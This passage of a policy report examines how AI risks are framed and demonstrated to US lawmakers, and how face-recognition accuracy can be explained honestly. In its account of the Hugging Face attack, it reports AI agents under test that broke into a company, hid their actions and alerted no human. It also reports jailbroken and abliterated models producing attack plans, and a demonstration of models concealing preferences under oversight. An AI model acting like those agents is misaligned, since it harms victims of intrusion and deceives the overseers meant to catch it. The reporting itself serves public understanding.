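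Krishnamoorthi then played a clip from *The Matrix* as an example of an AI army that had "broken loose from human control". He said no AI should be released until "we know it is safe", and that he was working on an AGI Safety Act to require this. He also warned that China wanted to dominate AGI to spy on and suppress Americans. These are different dangers, because nobody controls the machines in the film, while Beijing would control the AI that spied on Americans. Export controls might help with China, but they would not stop an American company from losing control of its own model.

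Beall described two races. The United States was competing with China for commercial and military advantage, while humanity was in a race "against time" as companies moved towards superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. He asked Congress for a classified programme to test for loss of control and weaponisation, and suggested narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. Clark (2025), the head of policy at the AI company Anthropic, treated safety as part of the race with China, calling victory "a necessary but not sufficient achievement".

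Members then raised loss of control themselves. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Democratic Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether a country, "including our own", could lose control of an AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Republican Nathaniel Moran asked about AI that does AI research. Democrat Seth Moulton wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses. Republican Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

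Transformer considered this a turning point. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was also encouraged, but noted that most of the talk was still about beating China and that Tokuda left no time for an answer. The hearing shows that Congress can seriously discuss loss of control under a China framing, but that competition with China can take up most of the discussion.

Another witness, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, warned that America could fail "if we take counsel of our fears and slow our momentum". Johnson, though alarmed about AI, asked whether safety would slow progress. Clark answered that airbags and seat belts had helped sell more cars. Mahnken replied that too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down, and that he saw no similar conversation in China. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* focused on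 this trade-off.

Clark's answer works for safety measures that also make a product better, but not for those that delay a release or stop a project, which are what people asking for restraint want. In a race, slowing down looks like helping the other side, so a speaker who opens with competition with China and then asks for a pause has given the audience a strong argument against it.

Some requests avoid this problem. Chip controls, better security at AI companies and government testing all make sense to someone who mainly wants to win, and so might limits that both countries can verify. Even so, when Beall proposed talks with Beijing, he assured members that he was not suggesting "Facebook friend requests" and that America would still compete vigorously.

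Alarm at the hearing also did not mean that Congress was ready to regulate. Transformer reported that Congress seemed about to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that same week. Congress soon dropped the moratorium, but several Republican senators had opposed it before the hearing, so the hearing may not explain the reversal.

### April 2026: every worry in one room

Members raised many of these framings together on 16 April 2026, at a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report that Rep. Dave Min's office reposted, members asked about government data in chatbots, AI-generated pornography, energy use and how to attract AI firms to their districts. Many worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers because of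 its apparent ability to hack major institutions. Min, a Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress failed to prepare for AI's effects.

Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of Omaar's think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but said the government should seriously fund AI safety research. Beall warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected national security concerns.

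Worry about AI was widespread, but lawmakers did not agree on the risks. Republican John McGuire feared that an AI system might refuse, on moral grounds, to let US forces take lethal action, while Democrat Yassamin Ansari worried about the administration's use of AI in the war with Iran. A developer would be unlikely to satisfy both by promising a "safer" model.

Members were still concerned about China after they added extinction to their worries about AI. *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, records that the select committee met the same day to discuss China's efforts to steal American AI. In *Transcript*, Carson opened for the Democrats by recalling that the 2025 hearing had made clear the high stakes of competition with China.

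### Should a speaker lead with extinction?

Some advocates of action on AI think speakers should start with existing harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how to assess public risks, quotes the editorial to dispute it. Others mention catastrophe but put it further down a list, as Senator Hickenlooper did in his letter. They hope to keep the attention of people who would dismiss an opening about human extinction.

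ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, instead raises the risk of extinction directly. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes 140 introductory briefings for British parliamentarians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. The group asked them to support a statement that begins by saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chiefs consider the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The staffers and members of Parliament who saw it early on all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians have since signed the statement.

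This is good evidence that the early advice was wrong, at least in Britain. But ControlAI did not try a second statement on a comparable group, so the result isn't evidence that opening with extinction works better than another opening. Support also grew for other reasons. García Martínez says that the first ten supporters were the hardest to get, and that recruitment sped up after 40 or 50 as members introduced colleagues and constituents sent emails. She also says that sexualised deepfakes, a present harm, made some parliamentarians look harder at AI.

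The statement is milder than its reputation. It attributes the extinction warning to famous people, praises the benefits of specialised AI, says that superintelligence would endanger national security, and asks the British government to keep a promise to regulate. A member of Parliament could sign it mainly out of concern for national security and support for regulation. Members of Congress considering a similar statement would also be in a different political system, with more lobbying from AI companies.

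The evidence is better on whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some read five headlines and short summaries about existential risks. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

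The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. In one experiment, their readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The next, larger experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

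This makes it unlikely that a speaker who mentions extinction will cause listeners to stop caring about deepfakes. But the participants were members of the public, and policymakers' committees have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the result leaves open whether existential risk displaces other subjects from institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A committee that spends an hour on superintelligence has one less hour for facial recognition, even if every member cares about both.

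The evidence from Congress is only anecdotal. Tokuda and Crane, from opposite parties, brought up catastrophe in front of colleagues, so the subject is no longer disqualifying, though the two may be unusual. Until someone tests both openings on similar offices, what the speaker is asking for is probably the best guide to which one to use. A speaker who wants a ban on superintelligence has to explain extinction early, because neither jobs nor competition with China would justify such a ban. A speaker who wants more money for government testing can make an honest case from cyberattacks, then add that the same tests would help detect loss of control.

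### Do the framings split the parties?

Rivalry with China and some children's issues appeal to both parties. Other framings can seem nonpartisan until someone proposes a rule. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Schiff, Robin Jacobson and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied four state efforts to regulate AI. In the survey, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators should take more seriously.

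The parties differed more over remedies and particular uses. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans supported formal government regulation. On police use of AI, 51 percent of Democrats but only 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Only about 2 percent of the legislators invited took part, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

The case studies show how a framing can change a bill. In 2019 an Idaho Republican proposed rules for software that helps decide whether defendants stay in jail before trial. Supporters first said the software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. The sponsor then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The bill passed unanimously, but only after legislators had removed the bill's original requirement to show that the software was free of bias.

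Illinois legislators agreed across party lines in 2019 that employers should tell applicants when AI analyses their video interviews, but a small group of Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. A year later, limits on facial recognition in schools and policing won Republican support there, after six academics had backed them and the software's makers had found few allies.

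Besides their framing, the bills differed in how much they demanded, whom they affected and who testified, so we can't simply conclude that transparency unites the parties and race divides them. In Idaho, a trade group for bail insurers helped write the bill because the software threatened its members' business. The researchers looked only at bills that became law, and their data predate ChatGPT. They warn that early agreement on light rules may be a "pseudo-consensus" that breaks down when legislators propose stronger ones.

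Some of the vocabulary has since become partisan in Washington. The researchers note that the federal AI Safety Institute, to which Bourgon wanted companies to report, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They also quote Vice President JD Vance telling a 2025 summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. A speaker meeting an administration official might now do better to say "testing" or "security" instead of "safety", provided the request stays the same.

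Neither party has a single position on AI, though. Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, reports that at a January hearing House Democrats attacked the Trump administration's campaign against AI regulation. But six months earlier, Republican senators Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul had reportedly asked their own leader to drop the moratorium on state rules. And Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025) cites research by Heonuk Ha that found congressional Democrats more active on AI legislation and more positive about promoting AI.

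Democrats also disagree among themselves about data centres. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause on them, while State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who had previously wanted a three-year pause, is campaigning to extend it.

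## Which demonstrations, incidents and test results have made officials pay attention?

Since 2023, officials have seen concrete examples of AI risk, including a box of test tubes, chatbots without safeguards and a real break-in at a technology company. Some were followed by letters and investigations, while others drew good attendance but little further action. None was a controlled experiment, so it is hard to know whether they caused what followed. An official who wrote a letter a month after a demonstration might have written it anyway. Readers can still compare what officials saw with what they did next.

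### Test tubes at the White House

In April 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, briefed White House officials on how AI could help terrorists. He brought a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and Casagrande had gotten the recipe from a chatbot. The month comes from Bloomberg's podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*.

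Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seems to have prepared the tubes. According to *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, he asked ChatGPT for help with a deadly pathogen, packed the unassembled pieces in a box and gave it to a colleague to take to a White House meeting. The story does not name the colleague, but the two accounts almost certainly describe the same event.

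The briefing alarmed White House officials, Bloomberg reports. That October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that required, among other things, a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. But CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from a Georgetown University research centre, points out that biosecurity experts had been recommending mandatory screening for decades, so the tubes probably added urgency to an existing proposal. A year later, Biden's homeland security adviser made a similar argument in *Remarks by Dr. Liz Sherwood-Randall* (Sherwood-Randall, 2024), warning about what chatbots might allow people with less scientific training to do.

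The tubes were good evidence that a scientist could get correct instructions from a chatbot and obtain the materials, but weak evidence that a novice could, because Esvelt already knew the biology and could tell a good answer from a bad one. Sceptics told the Times that the information is already on the internet and that making a virus takes years of hands-on practice.

Later research is mixed. The Times describes one study in which ChatGPT outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work. Other research, including a study that AI companies backed, found that chatbots helped novices learn some lab skills but were not much use for the full range of tasks needed to make a virus. The officials had good reason to look into the risk, but the box could not show them how large the risk was.

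### An exhibition in the Rayburn building

On 24 February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, hosted demonstrations by research teams from 14 universities in the Rayburn House Office Building. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, joined congressional staffers as they tried AI tools that designed viruses, faked people's voices and misrepresented drone deployments, according to the group's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025).

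One team came from MAIA, an AI alignment group at MIT. Its *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025* describes the team's two demonstrations. The first was a system that collects public information about businesses and phones them with a synthetic voice. MAIA planned to play recorded calls and, when feasible, to make a live one to a business that had agreed to take part. It warned that someone could use such a system to flood congressional offices with calls from fake constituents, an example well suited to staffers whose offices take constituent calls all day. The second was about AI models that hide their preferences when they detect human oversight.

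There is little documented response to the exhibition. Foster gave the opening remarks, but he had supported the event from the start, and the Center for AI Policy named no other member who came. The Center's only claim about results was that it felt "confident" the exhibition would help motivate Congress to pass legislation. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that by September 2026 Foster was leading a push for a House select committee on AI, but crediting the exhibition for that would go beyond the evidence.

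The format may have been part of the problem. A staffer who visited only MAIA's two demonstrations would have left with seven policy recommendations, from watermarks on synthetic voices to international standards modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and 13 other universities also took part.

### Members type their own questions

The House Homeland Security Committee got a stronger reaction in 2026 by letting members type the prompts themselves. On 22 April it held a closed-door session for House members with the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), which the Department of Homeland Security funds at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), a Politico report reprinted by the committee, describes the session.

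NCITE had asked two AI models for a plan to attack a public celebration in Washington. The ordinary model refused, but an "abliterated" model, whose ability to refuse had been disabled, produced step-by-step instructions. At the session, members put their own questions to models without safeguards. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's Republican chairman, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

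Several members came out alarmed. Republican August Pfluger called what he had seen "very scary", and his colleague Andy Ogles said that Congress was "light years behind", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The committee then invited NCITE back for an all-day exhibition for all of Congress on 1 September. NCITE (2026) describes three staffers at a laptop there, one of whom had got a chatbot to plan a terrorist attack and then typed, "Should I do this?" The chatbot answered, "Yes, you should." The staffer called it "a real wake-up call".

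Pedro Allende, the department's under secretary for science and technology, said at the September event that typing the question oneself was "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson". His department funds NCITE, so he is not a neutral judge, but the second invitation is some evidence that he was right.

Few of the members who saw models answer questions could judge whether the answers were any good. Representative Gabe Evans told Politico that the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. Although that sounds terrifying, a chatbot's answer does not make it easier to get the material, which is the hardest part of making a bomb.

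The demonstration also led some members to a remedy that doesn't match the problem. Pfluger concluded that "guardrails need to be attached" and that Congress should work with industry. But NCITE counts more than 5,000 "abliterated" models, with their safeguards removed, that people can download for free and run on their own computers. A rule requiring OpenAI or Anthropic to keep safeguards on their chatbots would not affect those models. Presenters should explain this before a member starts drafting a bill.

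### Mythos and the letter from 35 members

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model whose hacking abilities worried members at the April roundtable. The company reported that Mythos had found thousands of severe flaws, unknown to the software's maintainers, in every major operating system and web browser.

Within days, by 10 April, the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had warned bank chiefs about the model, according to a Reuters report that members of Congress later cited. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI separately gave House Homeland Security Committee staff classified briefings on their newest cyber models, Axios reported. On 13 May, Anthropic showed the committee Mythos at work in one of the first live demonstrations Congress had received, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look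 at advanced AI tool* (2026).

The same day, 35 House members wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose White House office coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. Latta, a Republican, and Matsui, a Democrat, led the letter, and 18 other Republicans and 15 other Democrats signed it (Latta and Matsui, 2026). Their seven requests included a plan for handling a large number of newly discovered flaws, early access to such models for vetted defenders, and a process for noticing sudden jumps in what AI can do. They asked for a staff briefing within 30 days and a written reply within 45.

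This is an unusually specific response. The members went beyond hacking and asked the government to watch for new AI abilities in biological, chemical and nuclear work and in AI research itself.

Many of the signers were already interested in AI. They included Obernolte and Trahan, who released the draft of the Great American AI Act three weeks later, and Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi and Moran, who had spoken at the 2025 hearing on China. In Zelizer's experiment, briefings mainly influenced legislators who were inclined to agree, and Mythos may have had a similar effect by giving interested members a reason to act together.

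Senate Democrats also published a letter asking the Department of Homeland Security for a plan on AI-enabled hacking by 1 July. The House committee's cybersecurity panel held a hearing on 4 June, where the witnesses included Google executive Sandra Joyce (Joyce, 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). The hearing was one of a series of briefings and hearings, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. But Lawfare doubted that Cairncross's office was driving the administration's response to Mythos. If it wasn't, the 35 members may have written to the wrong office.

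The 35 signatures on the letter about a company's report on its own test look odd next to the two on an earlier letter about a real attack. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its AI to attack 30 entities, including government agencies. Two senators, Democrat Hassan and Republican Ernst, wrote to Cairncross on 2 December to ask whether the hackers had targeted the United States and whether the White House knew of similar cases, according to Cybersecurity Dive (Hassan and Ernst, 2025).

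Signatures are a crude measure, since some senators prefer to write in pairs and attention to AI was rising anyway. But unlike the earlier report, the Mythos announcement concerned software that every congressional office uses, and it was harder to dismiss as advertising because Anthropic had given up sales by withholding the model.

### The Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had got into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI models were responsible and had broken in during a test of their hacking abilities.

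The first letters from Congress came fairly quickly. Ogles (2026) wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman on 31 July as chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee's cyber panel. He raised two limits of safeguards, that attackers can overcome them and that they can also stop defenders from using a model to investigate an attack. Pfluger had taken a simpler lesson from the April demonstration. On 10 August Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for hearings, a full investigation and federal guardrails.

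More details came out in late August. According to Casar's second letter, about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had coordinated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents tried to hide what they had done, and none alerted a human. OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued.

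Senator Josh Hawley then opened an investigation as chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He sent Altman 16 questions in a letter dated 9 September, with answers and documents due by 1 October. He called OpenAI's decision to continue testing "reckless" and complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI faces US Senate probe into Hugging Face hack*.

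Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on the same day about what he called a "more sprawling and significant campaign" by the agents than OpenAI had first disclosed. He wanted answers by 24 September on matters including earlier failures to contain models and limits on outside investigators, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a closed briefing for colleagues the following week. One of the three speakers was Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had taken part in an outside investigation of the attack, LaCasse reported.

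The attack was only one reason for this burst of activity. Hawley's letter also cited three Anthropic researchers who had said that week that AI had a greater than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). His inquiry began seven weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure but soon after both the detailed report and the researchers' warnings, so we can't separate the effects of the report and the warnings.

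The attack had some advantages over any demonstration. Nobody had arranged it for Congress, and the victim announced it before OpenAI did. It also raised questions that investigating committees are good at asking, such as who knew what and when, and why the tests continued. Senators could ask these without having a view on superintelligence. But a single incident is poor evidence of how often AI agents behave like this, and members would need figures from many tests to judge that.

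### Why some cases got a response

The evidence in all these cases was concrete, recent and understandable without technical training. Sometimes it was also personal, as with Garbarino's question about kidnapping. Michael Moore, the chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, uses a tool from the nonprofit CivAI to show election officials what AI can fake. "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you," he told Pluribus News in *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*.

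The Rayburn exhibition also had most of these qualities, but it produced no documented action. One difference is that the evidence that did lead to action concerned something an office was already responsible for. The House Homeland Security Committee oversees the government's work against terrorism, so it already had a reason to care about chatbots that plan attacks. The National Cyber Director already coordinated work on software flaws, and Hawley's subcommittee already dealt with disasters. In May, Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies to lack early access to models that could be used for hacking, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). His committee oversees those agencies, so he could say this without a new theory of AI risk.

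The hosts also differed. An advocacy group invited people to the Rayburn building, while a committee chairman invited members to see NCITE. The choice of host may be the more useful lesson for someone planning a demonstration, but this is only a guess from two cases. AI had also become far more capable in the 14 months between the two events, and the second audience may have been more worried to begin with.

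### Staged conditions

CivAI gave about two dozen private demonstrations in Washington of an app that got popular AI models to produce what looked like instructions for making biological weapons. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* reports that senior national security staff in one congressional office were shocked, because an AI company's lobbyists had told them two weeks earlier that safeguards prevented this. In a demonstration, however, the presenter chooses the model, the question and often the answer that the audience sees.

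TIME's reporter saw older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and AI companies had since tightened the safeguards on their newer ones. The reporter could not tell whether the instructions would work, and Anthropic had found in its own trials that Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below its threshold for danger. CivAI replied that independent biologists had found the steps "by and large correct". The lobbyists may therefore have been right about their latest product and CivAI right about models that people could still use, so a staffer would have needed to hear from both.

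A demonstrator can prevent much of this confusion by stating the model's name, age and safeguards, how much a person helped it, and which parts of the demonstration are recorded. In April, NCITE concealed the names of its models, perhaps for good security reasons, which made it harder for members to know whose product worried them. It also compared an ordinary model with an abliterated one, which was better practice because the audience could see what removing the safeguards changed.

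Letting officials ask their own questions makes a demonstration harder to rig, but it doesn't help them judge the answers. They need their own specialist in the room for that, such as someone from CAISI.

### The most striking case

People who want attention show the worst thing they have found. The transcripts in the Times story came from a small group of experts, some of whom had spent years probing chatbots for dangerous answers. Anyone shown a dozen alarming conversations needs to know whether they came from 20 attempts or 20,000.

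The Times partly addressed this problem by showing the transcripts to seven other experts in virology and biosecurity and asking the companies to respond. One expert found some of the chatbots' strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". The companies said the conversations lacked enough detail for anyone to cause harm. A speaker with a frightening transcript can do the same before a briefing, then report the number of attempts and what the reviewers disagreed about.

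Striking cases can distort policy even when they are completely accurate. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, say Casagrande's tubes sent officials a powerful message, but argue that governments and companies now focus too much on a lone terrorist with a virus. They think chemical weapons, explosives and attacks by states or organised groups get too little attention, and that each needs its own safety tests. Mythos may have had a similar effect. The White House order that followed in June covered cybersecurity but not biological risks, according to *Five Things* in the newsletter mattsbiodefense (2026), although the 35 members had asked about both. A speaker can reduce this risk by naming two or three less dramatic dangers that the same remedy should cover.

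### Results from the company that sells the model

Almost everything Congress first knew about Mythos came from Anthropic. More than 99 percent of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched at the time of the announcement, so the company withheld many of the details. This was responsible, but it meant that outsiders could not check most of the company's claim.

Latta and Matsui were careful to write "according to Anthropic" before the figures in their letter. Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026) then cited the letter, rather than Anthropic, as the source for the thousands of flaws. A reader of that story could easily have thought members of Congress had established the number themselves.

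A company's demonstration can also lead officials to a conclusion that suits the company. After the session on 13 May, a committee aide told Government Executive that it had reinforced the urgency of getting the most advanced American models to federal agencies. Anthropic sells such models, and members at the same session asked about its legal dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk. The aide may well have been right, since agencies need to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, but the conclusion would have been stronger if it had come from a source with no commercial interest.

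General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency, briefed the two senior members of the Senate Intelligence Committee on Mythos, a model his agency reportedly had access to. Outside checks are harder after an incident, because the company holds the records. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack, but Axios described their work as incomplete and limited in scope. Blumenthal also complained of reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. Anyone who passes on a company's result should name the company as the source and say what outsiders have been able to check.

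### Fading attention

The officials who saw Casagrande's test tubes worked under President Biden, who left office in January 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, and several top biosecurity experts left the government in 2025, including the leading scientist on the National Security Council. The Times reported that they had not been replaced by April 2026, though a White House official said some staff still worked on biodefence. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that by August the White House was trying to rebuild its defences against biological attacks after cuts had depleted its expertise.

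Hawley and the 35 members both set deadlines, which are the usual protection against this, but a company or an agency can miss them. Casar wrote to OpenAI a second time because it hadn't answered key questions from his August letter.

The more durable approach is to make someone responsible for tracking AI advances. The 35 members asked for a permanent process to detect sudden jumps in AI capability and a way to brief Congress promptly when one affects national security. If the administration sets this up, Congress will learn of the next model like Mythos even if its developer would prefer not to disclose it.

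## How can the accuracy of an AI system be explained without misleading?

Policymakers who ask how well an AI system works usually hear a single percentage. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, complained in 2019 that people think of accuracy as the score on a math exam, where each answer is either right or wrong. AWS had an interest in defending its face recognition software, but the complaint is fair. An AI system can make different kinds of mistakes, and each kind often harms different people.

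### A million travellers

A *false positive* is a case that a system flags by mistake, and a *false negative* is one that it should have flagged but missed. When an airport uses face recognition to find wanted people, a false positive gets an innocent traveller stopped and a false negative lets a wanted person through.

Suppose a tool screens a million travelers, 100 of whom are wanted. It catches 99 percent of the wanted people and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

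| | Wanted | Not wanted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The tool is right about 990,000 of the 1 million travellers, so its maker can truthfully call it 99 percent accurate. But only about 1 in 100 of the travellers it flags is wanted. An officer who has heard "99 percent accurate" may treat a flagged traveller as almost certainly wanted.

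The reason is the *base rate*, which is how common the thing looked for is among all the cases examined. Here it is 1 in 10,000, so a small error rate among the innocent produces far more flags than a high success rate among the wanted. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of wanted people the tool catches and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are right = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

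Now suppose police use the same tool only on people they already have reason to suspect, and 1 in 10 of them is wanted. About 92 percent of the flags are then right. A vendor therefore can't say how likely a flag is to be right without knowing whom the buyer will use the tool on.

Overall accuracy is close to useless for anything rare. A tool that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.99 percent of these travellers.

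Most such tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the *threshold*, the score above which the tool raises a flag. If the airport raises its threshold, the tool might catch only 90 of the 100 wanted people but wrongly flag just 1 in 10,000 of the others. False flags would fall from 9,999 to about 100, and nearly half of all flags would be right, but ten wanted people would get through instead of one.

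Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens after the system flags someone. A second look at a passport delays a traveller by a minute, but someone who is wrongfully arrested can lose their job. Policymakers can judge this trade without knowing how the software works, and they should not leave the decision to whoever set the defaults.

### Congress against 25,000 arrest photos

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California tested Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, on every member of Congress. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes the test, which cost $12.33. The ACLU built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photos and searched it for each member's face, using Amazon's default settings. The software matched 28 members to photos of other people.

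The 28 included Republicans and Democrats, among them the civil rights leader John Lewis and John Moolenaar, who later chaired the House hearing on AI and China. Snow asked Congress for a moratorium on police use of face recognition. The same day, according to the ACLU, Lewis and another falsely matched member, Jimmy Gomez, wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to demand a meeting.

Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong threshold. The default was 80 percent confidence, which a spokesperson called acceptable for "hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying individuals. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) reports that the spokesperson advised police to use at least 95 percent, while a blog post by Matt Wood, an Amazon general manager, recommended 99 percent. Amazon also reran the test on a larger dataset and said the misidentification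 rate fell to zero.

Amazon was right that the threshold matters, but its advice protects people only if police follow it. A source told Gizmodo that investigators at one of Amazon's police customers used no threshold, although their policy barred them from acting on a possible match alone. Without a threshold, a search returns the closest faces in the database, however poor the resemblance.

The 80 percent threshold is also easy to misread as an 80 percent chance that a match is correct. All 28 matches met it and were wrong. Few if any members of Congress were in the arrest photos, so almost any match had to be an error. For the same reason, neither the ACLU's test nor Amazon's rerun could measure how many genuine matches the police would lose by raising the threshold to 99 percent.

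#### Five percent or two in a million?

Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots* reported that the software falsely matched 28 of the 535 members of Congress, or about 5 percent. The software compared each member with 25,000 photos, about 13.4 million pairs of faces in all, so the error rate was also about 2 per million comparisons. Both figures are accurate, but an opponent of the technology will prefer to quote the 5 percent and a vendor the 2 per million.

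A policymaker deciding whether police may search passers-by against a database of arrest photos needs the 5 percent figure, which is the share of innocent people who would come up as a match. The 2 per million figure is more useful for a phone lock or a passport gate, where the software compares each face with one photo. It also helps predict how false matches change as a database grows. If the same error rate held in a search of 1.6 million mugshots, an innocent person would get more than three false matches on average. This estimate assumes the software treats a search as a series of separate comparisons, which not every product does.

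### Whose faces?

People of colour made up 20 percent of Congress but nearly 40 percent of the ACLU's false matches. The software wrongly matched roughly 10 percent of the members of colour and 4 percent of the rest. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only 28 errors, but chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in 50 tests.

In a study published in December 2019, NIST, the federal standards institute, ran 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. In one-to-one matching, which checks whether two photos show the same person, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces. NIST thought that more diverse training photos might explain this,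 but it did not test that explanation.

NIST also searched for faces in an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots, which is closer to what police do. False positives were more common for African American women, but not with every algorithm. The algorithms whose false positive rates varied least between demographic groups were also among the most accurate.

People can quote this study selectively, whether to argue for banning face recognition ("up to 100 times") or to sell it (the results of the best algorithms). Patrick Grother, the study's main author, warned that it is usually wrong to generalise across algorithms. A committee should therefore ask an agency which algorithm it uses and how that algorithm performed.

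A ratio between two error rates can mislead unless the rates are given with it. Suppose an algorithm makes one false match per million comparisons for one group and ten per million for another. At a passport gate, where each traveler is compared with one photo, both groups rarely get false matches. But in a search of 25,000 photos, about 2.5 percent of innocent people in the first group would get a false match, compared with about 22 percent in the second.

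NIST still tests algorithms, and its *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, lists each one-to-one algorithm's lowest and highest false positive rates across ages, sexes and regions of birth. NIST first adjusts each algorithm's threshold so that it makes 30 false matches per million comparisons overall. NIST compares only people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, who are harder to tell apart, so this rate is not directly comparable to Amazon's 2 per million in the ACLU's test.

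Better photography would reduce false negatives, which often come from poor lighting or a badly angled camera, but it will not close the gaps in false positives, which NIST finds even in good photos. In slides with data up to 2026, Grother describes "broad durable gains" in accuracy and warns about organisations that keep using old algorithms.

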